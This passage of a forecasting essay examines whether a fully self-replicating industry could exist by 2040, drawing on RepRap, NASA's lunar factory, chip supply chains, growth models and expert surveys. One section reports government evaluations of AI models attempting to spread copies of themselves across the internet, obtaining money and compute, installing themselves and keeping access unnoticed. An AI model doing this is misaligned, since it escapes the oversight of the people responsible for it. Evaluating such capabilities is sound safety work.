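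Only an industry that passes the last test is fully self-replicating. A single humanoid robot will almost certainly never pass it, since one robot can't do the work of a copper mine and a chip factory. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) likewise describes collective replication by an array of machines in many factories as more plausible. Many of those machines might at first be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human operators.

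By that standard, an industrialized country is already a self-replicating system of people and machines, as Freitas and Gilbreath observe. It constantly makes new factories, power stations and tools, but it needs people to do so.

### Software that copies itself

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested AI models on the skills they would need to spread copies of themselves across the internet. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5 percent of attempts on 11 simplified tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60 percent of attempts.

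The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep access to them. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model could do this or would try to, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

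These results are more than a year old, and today's scores are probably higher because AI models have become much better at long software tasks. But even complete success would show only that software can take over part of the information side of closure, while people and existing factories still provide the rest.

### Robots that assemble robots

Researchers have built small self-copying machines since the 1950s. The geneticist Lionel Penrose, for example, made shaped blocks that hooked together into copies of a starting pair when he shook them in a box. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University reported a robot made of four motorized cubes, each 10 centimetres wide. It built a second robot in about two and a half minutes by bending over, picking up more cubes from fixed feeding points and stacking them.

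The copy could do the same, so the cubes did reproduce. But the robot only put four finished cubes in the right order. Each cube already contained a motor, electronics and magnets, and people refilled the feeding points.

Industry has used robots to assemble robots since the early 1980s. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that Fujitsu Fanuc, a Japanese maker of machine tools, announced in 1980. Robots there would make other robots and electronic equipment, supervised by 100 staff, and the plant would produce about $70 million of goods in its first year. Fanuc expected to produce $300 million a year within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce for that output.

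Freitas and Zachary expected such plants to set off a rapid feedback loop. Robots would make robots cheaper, cheaper robots would find more uses, and higher demand would lead to more automation. Robots did become cheaper and much more common over the following decades, but their numbers never showed runaway growth. Final assembly is only a small part of the work of making a robot. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 hours of human labour, counting everyone from the miners to the chip engineers, with 50 of those hours spent on assembly. If robots do all the assembly, each new robot still needs 950 hours of human work.

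A Japanese government-backed study in the mid-1970s described a metalworking factory in which ten people would replace about 750 and make some 2,000 different parts. Its goals explicitly included self-reproduction.

### RepRap and the lunar factory

RepRap is the best-known attempt to build a machine that makes its own parts. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in 2005 to design a 3D printer that could print as much of itself as possible, and published the designs for anyone to use. In May 2008 the first model, Darwin, printed the plastic parts for a second printer, which then began to print parts for a third.

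Darwin could print about half of its own parts, not counting screws and other fasteners. The rest had to be bought, including motors, metal rods, electronics and the plastic itself, and a person had to put the machine together. Measured by value, the share it could print would be well below half, since the printed brackets are among the cheapest parts. RepRap machines multiplied quickly for some years, but they relied on thousands of hobbyists to build them.

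NASA's lunar factory is much more ambitious, and remains the most detailed design for an industrial self-replicator. A team that met for ten weeks in the summer of 1980 proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, where robots would spend a year unpacking it and paving a platform 120 metres across with melted rock. Other robots would then dig up soil, which the factory would separate into its elements and turn into parts. A roof of solar cells would power the factory.

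| Part of the seed | Estimated mass |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15 to 76 tons |
| Solar roof | 22 tons |
| Paving robots | 12 tons |
| Casting and machining of parts | 0.1 to 20 tons |
| Mining robots | 4.4 tons |
| Robots for assembly and repair | 4 tons |
| Central computer | 2.2 tons |
| Everything else | 3 to 4 tons |
| Total | 63 to 146 tons |

The ranges are wide, and Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried about that much. It also assumed a copying time of one year, as a reasonable trial value, so later writers who cite the study as evidence that a factory can copy itself in a year are citing an assumption.

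Electronics are the weakest point. The team's table lists three tons, in brackets, for making them, but the total excludes that figure. Elsewhere the study lists microelectronics among the "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, so a factory might sensibly import them from Earth. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 percent closure was attainable, with the remaining 4 to 10 percent imported.

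The design could also run without full closure of information. People on Earth could steer the machines by remote control, or leave routine work to the computer and supervise the rest. The team thought complete closure was achievable in principle, but that partial closure might make more economic sense in the near term.

*Advanced automation for space missions*, a journal article about the study of the same name, says that the team assessed which technologies engineers would have to develop to make such missions feasible by the end of the 20th century. More than 45 years after the study, nobody has built the factory or a full-scale test version on Earth. Computing power was evidently not the main obstacle, because the computers the factory required have long been available. Its central computer needed 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) of memory, and one RTX 5090 graphics card has 16 times as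 much.

### What robots can do in late 2026

About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Most weld, paint or move objects along paths that engineers have programmed. They are fast and reliable as long as every part arrives in the expected position.

A self-replicating industry would also have to do the irregular work around these robots, such as repairing a leaking pump or threading a cable through a cabinet. Humanoid robots are one attempt to automate this work, but makers shipped only 19,100 of them in the first half of 2026, about one for every 250 industrial robots already in factories.

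Videos are poor evidence of what these robots can do, because a person may be controlling the robot off camera. In January 2024 Elon Musk published a video of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt, and soon acknowledged that the robot could not yet do this on its own. At a Tesla event that October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people helped control them remotely. Even when a robot is working on its own, the video may show the only success in twenty attempts. A useful report gives the number of attempts, the failures, the speed, and how often a person stepped in.

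Figure, an American robot maker, came closer to this in November 2025, when it described almost a year of work at BMW's car factory in South Carolina. Its robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Its standard for accuracy was more than 99 percent correct placements per shift.

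At that speed, a robot places 720 parts in a ten-hour shift. If it places exactly 99 percent correctly, it misplaces about seven, and someone has to notice and correct them. This is acceptable in a factory full of people, but in a factory without any, other machines would have to find and correct these errors as well as their own. The figures come from the company that sells the robot, and they cover a single task in a carefully prepared place. They are good evidence that a humanoid can do one factory job for months, but weak evidence that it can do the thousands of other jobs in a supply chain.

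Progress has been slow partly because training examples are scarce. Language models were trained on text that people had already written, whereas Forethought notes that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Generalist AI, a robotics company, said in late 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, an unusually large collection. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute would take about 70 million hours, roughly 260 times the length of Generalist AI's recordings.

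The comparison is loose, because an hour of video and an hour of reading teach different things, but it suggests that the shortage is a matter of cost rather than a permanent barrier. 35,000 workers wearing cameras for a 2,000-hour working year would record 70 million hours. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port also points to cameras worn by workers as a source, according to Daily Baltic's *Robots could build the factories that sideline human workers* (2026). Such recordings do not capture how hard a worker presses or pulls, though, and a human hand moves differently from a robot's.

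Port describes another obstacle that data alone may not remove. While a robot is working, objects fall or break, people get in the way, and the goal may change. A program that makes a mistake can usually restart from a saved file, but a robot that drops a glass tube has to sweep up the pieces and find another.

### Why chips are the hardest part

An industry that could make everything in a robot except its chips would still depend on the chip supply chain, which may be the most complicated in the world.

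Chipmaking begins with silicon that contains at most about one foreign atom per billion. Manufacturers melt it in crucibles of very pure quartz and pull out a single large crystal, which they cut into wafers 30 centimetres across. Much of that quartz comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped production there in September 2024.

A chip factory then builds the circuits layer by layer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away the unwanted material and clean the surface. The Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association say the whole process takes 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the chip, and uses more than 50 types of equipment and as many as 300 materials. The wafer spends about three months in the factory, or up to five for advanced chips. Testing and packaging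 can take another six weeks.

Small error rates compound over many steps, as they do in long software tasks. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the wafers come through undamaged. At Figure's standard of 99 percent, only about one wafer in 23,000 would.

Making the most advanced chips requires a lithography machine that projects patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it onto the wafer, because ordinary lenses would absorb it. The machine has around 100,000 parts and weighs more than 150 tons, which is more than NASA's entire lunar seed. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024.

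ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers. To copy the chip industry, machines would have to do the work of those suppliers and of the companies that supply them. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, and ASML more than 40,000. Chip factories are already highly automated, with carriers on overhead rails moving wafers between machines. People there mainly install, adjust and repair the equipment and work out why a batch has failed. These skilled, irregular jobs are among the least likely to suit a robot that has learned to load sheet metal.

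A self-replicating industry might manage with simpler chips. Factories were making controllers for motors and sensors decades ago with much less demanding equipment, and they still do. For a robot's main computer, the main drawback of older technology is energy use. Since 2000, chips have become about 14 times more efficient every decade, so a chip built with methods from twenty years earlier uses roughly 200 times as much energy for the same work. A computer that needs 30 watts with modern chips would then need about 6 kilowatts. That is too much for a walking robot, but a building full of older chips could control many robots by radio if it had enough power.

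Simpler chips would need fewer kinds of machines to make, but they would still require pure silicon, clean rooms, lithography and long sequences of exact steps. No country can currently make advanced chips entirely on its own, so the smallest unit that can reproduce all of modern industry spans several continents.

### When five percent is missing

Ninety-five percent closure sounds nearly complete, but the missing five percent can still control growth. The number of machines an industry can build in a year is at most

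machines = imported parts available ÷ imported parts per machine

Suppose a robot weighs 100 kilograms, including 5 kilograms of chips and other parts from outside suppliers. Robots make everything else, and their output doubles every year, starting at 10,000 robots a year. The suppliers can deliver 5,000 tons of parts in the first year, enough for a million robots, and their capacity grows by 5 percent a year.

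| Years from the start | Output if it doubled every year | Output the imports allow | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.0 million | 10,000 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 1.3 million | 320,000 |
| 7 | 1.3 million | 1.4 million | 1.3 million |
| 8 | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 15 | 330 million | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |

Output would double every year for the first seven years, and an observer might conclude that the imports did not matter. After that, output would grow only as fast as the supply of imported parts, doubling every 14 years however quickly the robots could make the other 95 percent. A stockpile of parts would delay the slowdown but not change the long-run growth rate.

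The missing share could fall below 5 percent. If the robots learn to make four fifths of the imported parts, each robot needs only 1 kilogram from outside, and the same supply is enough for five times as many robots. That allows a little over two more doublings before growth slows again. To keep doubling every year in this example, the industry would have to cut the imported share by almost half each year. After ten years, imports would be down to about 8 grams per robot, and those would probably be the chips.

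*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes a gradual path of this kind for the Moon. People would land as little as 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years and operate it remotely. The first machines could not reproduce fully, but each generation would make more of the next one's parts and need less human control, until the industry reached full closure. In the paper's simple model, the industry would by then have grown to between 156 tons with 60 humanoid robots and 40,000 tons with as many as 100,000. These results depend on every step working, and nobody has yet shown that machines can make the final and most difficult parts.

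Another reply is that people can supply the missing share, and can expand the supply much faster than 5 percent a year. The number of AI chips sold has recently been growing about 1.8-fold a year. If robot makers could obtain chips at that rate, imports would hardly slow them down at first, though they would have to compete with data centres for the same factories. Forethought also expects AI systems to direct human workers before robots replace them, which would make people more productive in the jobs that robots can't yet do.

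The number of robots could therefore grow rapidly without full self-replication, as long as people keep running the parts of industry that machines can't. Those people could also stop the growth by withholding what they produce. The NASA team considered factories deliberately built without some process or software needed for replication, but foresaw that a black market in "bootstrap kits" could supply whatever was missing.

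## How fast a self-replicating industry could grow

If AI and robots could do every job in the supply chain, from the copper mine to the chip factory, the number of human workers would no longer limit production. Production could then grow as fast as machines could build more mines, factories and robots. Two recent analyses conclude that such an industry might double in size about once a year.

Both results assume full automation and describe how fast industry would grow afterward. They don't estimate when full automation will arrive. Neither requires computing power to keep doubling, because both start from machines that companies can already build.

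### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect this "industrial explosion" to begin after AI has taken over most thinking work. They expect it to move more slowly than progress in AI, because building robots takes much longer than copying software.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. The AI advises each worker and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office staff moving into manual jobs. The last factor is probably too high for the world as a whole, where manual workers already far outnumber office staff.

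In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers and can make more machines without them. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Small organisms multiply faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore consider days or weeks a reasonable guess at the fastest possible doubling time. Davidson also argued for weekly doubling in a later podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* The comparison with animals is loose because animals only reproduce themselves, while these machines would also have to make everything else an economy needs.

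### Two estimates of the first doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate for the second stage compares the capital in factories with what those factories produce:

doubling time = value of existing capital ÷ value of new capital produced each year

Forethought applies it to American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Forethought's text has "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, which must be a mistake. According to official data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of studies by Damon Binder, all private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion.

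Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. This assumes the new capital sits idle until the doubling is complete. If it is used immediately, capital grows at a continuous rate of 48 percent a year and doubles in about 1.4 years (0.69 ÷ 0.48). Some output must also replace capital that wears out. If half the capital is machinery that loses 15 percent of its value a year and half is buildings that lose 3 percent, growth falls to 39 percent and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

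Davidson and Hadshar start from a simple estimate that the doubling time is two years, then adjust it by judgment. Slow construction and labour costs make that estimate too optimistic, but automated factories could run day and night, and very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on roughly a year or less. Without the gain from AI managers, their estimate would stay near two years.

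The calculation also leaves out the industries that supply manufacturing. The $2.6 trillion of value that manufacturing adds excludes the ore, electricity and transport that factories buy, and the mines, power stations and railways that provide them would have to double too.

The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes the robot, because that cost is spread over many years of production. Doubling the number of robots within months would require building new factories just as quickly, at great expense. That raises the estimate to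 one or two years, though cheap AI labour in design and management might bring it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first.

They are also less certain than the headline figure suggests. Their main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but the appendix concludes that it would take "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

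### Why the doublings might get shorter

Production costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable data for robots, so they looked at other industries. Computer hardware and similar products took 1 to 2.5 doublings of production to halve in cost, energy technologies took 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole took about 3. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take 1 to 5.

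Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The next three doublings would take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. At that pace, even an unlimited number of doublings would fit into less than five years, so something must stop this hyperbolic growth.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the number of robots. If robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there would be enough power for 100 trillion of them, a billion times the 100,000 or so humanoids built by 2025. Extending the learning curve over that whole range gives a final doubling time of a few days with slow learning, a few hours with the middle assumption and less than a second with fast learning. The last figure is absurd, a sign that the extrapolation goes far beyond the data.

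The factor of a billion is large mainly because humanoid robots are so new. Steelworks and power stations have existed for much longer and have far fewer doublings left. The same 5 percent of sunlight is about 500 times the energy the world uses now, so reaching it would take about nine doublings. If industry as a whole followed the middle learning curve, its doubling time would fall over those nine doublings from a year to about six and a half weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of capital may improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth.

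### Binder's input-output calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder avoids having to guess at the supply chain. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, and that the hardware is good enough because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. His growth rates apply only if both claims are right.

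The analysis uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

Binder combines the tables with a growth model by John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine. Assuming that all output goes back into production, Binder uses the model to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest without any running short of supplies.

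An economy with only two industries shows how it works. Suppose the same kind of machine can equip a machine shop or a steelworks:

- In a machine shop, one machine builds one new machine a year from 10 tons of steel.
- In a steelworks, one machine makes 20 tons of steel a year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Each shop machine uses half the steel that a steelworks machine makes, so the best mix is two shop machines for each steelworks machine. With 150 machines, 100 work in the shops and 50 in the steelworks, which make the 1,000 tons of steel the shops need each year. The shops build 100 machines a year, of which 15 replace worn-out ones. The growth rate is 85 ÷ 150, or 57 percent a year, and the economy doubles in about 1.2 years. If poorer ore halved the steelworks' output per machine, the best mix would be one to one, growth would fall to 40 percent, and doubling would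 take 1.7 years.

Binder's longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does this for 398 industries and adds two more, for robots and computing. The next table converts its growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
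| Industry has to build the robots and computers that replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Mines and wells need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Buildings take effect after 6 months and equipment after 1 month | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume a large part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder thinks an automated economy would fall between the last two columns of the table. His article reports a doubling time of 20 months if half of output is reinvested, but that figure appears to leave out the construction delays included in the table's 2.2 years.

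Robots have little effect on these results because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much compute, the economy would still double in 2.1 years with plants running as they do now.

Computing costs could matter more. Binder uses Carlsmith's middle estimate that matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. On that estimate, an eight-chip AI server would replace about 130 workers and cost about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the high end of Carlsmith's range, the same server would replace little more than one worker. Present chips are good enough for fast growth only if AI workers don't need much more compute than Binder assumes. In the discussion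 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he agreed that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expected computing costs to fall.

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 industrialized countries, using less detailed tables, and found similar growth rates in most of them. This suggests that the yearly doubling is not unique to American industry.

The tables contain no evidence about whether machines will ever be able to do all the work. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. Binder himself thinks that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which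 may be correct but is a claim about technology.

### The slower start from today's economy

The doubling times in the table apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries. Today's economy makes more consumer goods and fewer machines than that mix would. In the two-industry example, suppose only 30 of the 150 machines are in machine shops and the other 120 make steel, mostly for cars and homes. The shops can build only 30 machines in the first year, and half of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 10 percent instead of 57 percent.

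The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition across 71 industries, with consumption held at its present level. Binder measures progress by energy output, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand.

| Energy output | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | After 4.3 years | After 2.4 years |
| Four times | After 6.2 years | After 3.8 years |
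| Eight times | After 7.7 years | After 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction delays. With a half-year delay, half of output saved and plants running day and night, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Even these figures assume a planner who knows what every industry will need and follows the best path available. Real investors would misjudge demand and bid against each other for scarce machine tools. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first.

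In the same model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. If the number then keeps doubling every year, it reaches a billion about ten years after full automation. Musk's forecast of more than a billion robots by 2036 would fit this model only if full automation had arrived in 2026. If full automation arrived in 2036 instead, energy output would only just have doubled by 2040.

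### Construction, shipping and chip-making

A machine adds nothing to production while it is on a ship or in a half-built factory. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple formula for the effect of such delays in an economy with one industry:

growth rate = k × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Here k is how much new capital each unit of capital produces in a year, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The next table gives the resulting doubling times.

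| New capital per unit of capital each year | No delay | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 8 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 10 units | 25 days | 2.2 months | 4.8 months |

A three-month delay makes little difference to an economy that doubles about once a year. But with the same delay, an economy could double every week only if each unit of capital produced about 300,000 units of new capital a year. Davidson and Hadshar's last stage therefore needs machines that are quick to install as well as quick to build.

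George Hotz, an engineer whose company, comma, makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, has described such delays from experience. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), an attack on a scenario called AI 2040, he wrote that suppliers send the wrong part, parts fail after 20 minutes and chips warp in the soldering oven. He added that shipping by sea from China takes three weeks however clever the AI is, and that making a chip takes three months with so little human involvement that replacing people would not speed it up.

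Hotz was not responding to Binder or Forethought, and his examples weaken the case for a yearly doubling less than the case for a weekly one. Input-output tables record what real companies buy, so they already include the cost of ordinary scrap, faulty parts and breakdowns, but not the problems of starting up thousands of factories of a new kind at once, with untested equipment and suppliers who are also expanding. Binder accepts that AI can't remove the physical minimum times of chip factories and some other processes.

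A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a stronger objection, arguing that advanced chips might limit the growth of all physical capital because their supply chain is so complex and its lead times so long. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that making more of them early could compensate for long lead times. He conceded that his tables might obscure the bottleneck by counting chip production within a larger industry.

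This concession matters because Binder's capital data are much less detailed than his 398 industries suggest. The data cover only about 70 broad groups, and he gives each industry its group's average. Chip factories are therefore assigned the capital needs of the wider electronics industry, which are far lower per dollar of output than their own. The model also assumes no foreign trade, so it treats a lithography machine from the Netherlands as something American industry could make by its usual methods. Even if advanced chips are a small share of total cost, their supply could eventually limit growth, like the imported parts in the earlier robot example.

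### Remaining human jobs, energy and regulation

If machines learn most jobs but not all of them, Binder argues, the workers they replace could take over the rest. If one task in twenty still needed people, moving all workers to those tasks would allow production to grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before workers ran short. He expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

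The argument works best when people can quickly learn the jobs that machines still can't do. If the last such job were diagnosing failures in a chip factory's output, retraining millions of shop assistants might take many years. The economists Jones and Tonetti give historical evidence that tasks machines can't do limit the growth that better machines bring. They calculate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even with the same improvements in machines.

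Energy would slow growth sooner than most metals would. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building the capital for two doublings of the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do great damage to the climate. Not counting construction delays, an economy whose plants run day and night would double in about 1.4 years on nuclear energy, or about 1.5 years on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Binder has since agreed that four hours is not enough for a reliable supply and that more batteries can be expensive. The earlier table only doubles the capital needs of mines and wells, so it probably understates the cost of giving up fossil fuels.

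Metals cause fewer difficulties at first. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, and iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is scarcer. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, each ton of copper would need about 3.3 times as much mining capital as now. Miners would then be close to using ores so poor that the copper no longer forms separate grains, which makes extraction take at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, but it makes motors and transformers somewhat larger.

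Binder thinks his result is too cautious because it relies on tables that measure production in 2017 dollars, at prices set by factories staffed by people. A company run by machines would not need offices, lunches or driver's cabs. Cheap labour would also bring back older methods that used more workers and less machinery, and equipment would no longer have to last for decades. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such changes could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

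That estimate depends on several uncertain adjustments. For example, the top tenth of American plants produce at least 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant, but only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI might improve, such as management. Davidson and Hadshar assume a threefold gain from better-run firms, which looks far too high by comparison. Binder also assumes that permits and other official procedures take no time.

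Governments could forbid or restrict robot factories. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because some country would always be tempted by the profits and military power. If an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. But this argument holds only if a willing country could build an automated economy almost anywhere. As long as no country can make advanced chips alone, a few governments could slow the others by refusing to sell them chipmaking equipment.

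## Combining the steps into a forecast for 2040

A forecast for 2040 needs an exact endpoint. The popular claim implies the hardest of the four tests of self-replication, which requires an industry to make everything it consists of, including chips, without human labour. To pass by the end of 2040, the industry would have to have built a working copy of every kind of plant it depends on, and those copies would have to be making parts for further copies.

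### Working back from 2040

The latest possible start date depends on the chip factory. An advanced chip can take more than six months to make, test and package, so a copied factory would have to start work by about the middle of 2040. If building it took roughly three and a half years, like TSMC's first Arizona factory, machines would have to begin construction around the start of 2037, without needing people anywhere in the supply chain. Binder's growth model gives a similar date. With half-year construction delays, the automated economy in the model takes 4.3 years to double for the first time, so full automation would have to come by the autumn of 2036.

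The earlier stages are harder to time, and the figures for them here are guesses. At about today's pace, it might take three years to get from AGI to robots that can do nearly all physical jobs. It might take another four to build millions of them, install them in mines, machine shops and chip factories, and fix what goes wrong. If AI greatly speeds up engineering, the first stage might take one year, the second two years, and building the chip factory a year and a half.

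| What has to exist | Latest date at about today's pace | Latest date if AI speeds up the work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Start of 2030 | Start of 2036 |
| Robots that can do nearly all physical jobs | Start of 2033 | Start of 2037 |
| A whole supply chain that runs without people | Start of 2037 | Start of 2039 |
| A copied chip factory in production | Mid-2040 | Mid-2040 |

The stages can overlap, because companies are already developing robots without waiting for AGI. AGI could therefore come somewhat later than the table requires.

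### When researchers expect machines to do all work

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

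*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines the two milestones that AI Impacts asks about. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so a milestone can be reached before companies buy or install any such machines. The table gives the year in which the combined answers reach a 50 percent chance for each milestone.

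| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two dates ought to be close together, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are so far apart, but the order of the questions may contribute. Respondents gave a date for all occupations only after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and naming a job they expected to be among the last automated. People who have just thought about particular jobs may be slower to believe that machines will do all of them. Thinking about particular jobs is useful for forecasting self-replicating industry, which requires machines to do every job in the supply chain. In the 2023 survey, the combined answers put the chance of full automation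 by 2037 at only 10 percent, and the slower timetable requires full automation by that year.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half the respondents in which year a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers put machines that can do every task in 2040, and the second group's put them in 2057. A headline that researchers expect human-level AI "by 2040" could therefore be true of only half the sample.

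The 2024 sample has its own weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 percent replied. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its list from.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI using only occupations that are mainly non-physical. In every such occupation, a commercially available system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

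In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, while superforecasters gave 2047. News reports often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, and the overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

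The institute asks people to predict what the panel will say, because nobody can settle most of these questions by measurement. Such answers are easy to misreport, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, describes one correction. The experts predicted that, on average, 23 percent of panelists would choose the scenario in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030. The institute had reported that figure as the probability of rapid progress. An expert who expects 23 percent of colleagues to choose a scenario may still think the scenario is almost impossible.

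In the same survey, experts gave an average chance of 35 percent that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans, and greater than that of electricity. A self-replicating industry would surely have an effect that large, so experts who answer consistently should give it less than a 35 percent chance by 2040, and probably much less.

The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, does include robotics, since the system must be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In December 2024, the month of AI Impacts' survey, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that a system meeting all the question's conditions would exist by 2031. A robot that can assemble a model car would still be far from able to run a copper mine.

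### The AI Futures Project

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company using only such automated researchers would do better than one with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

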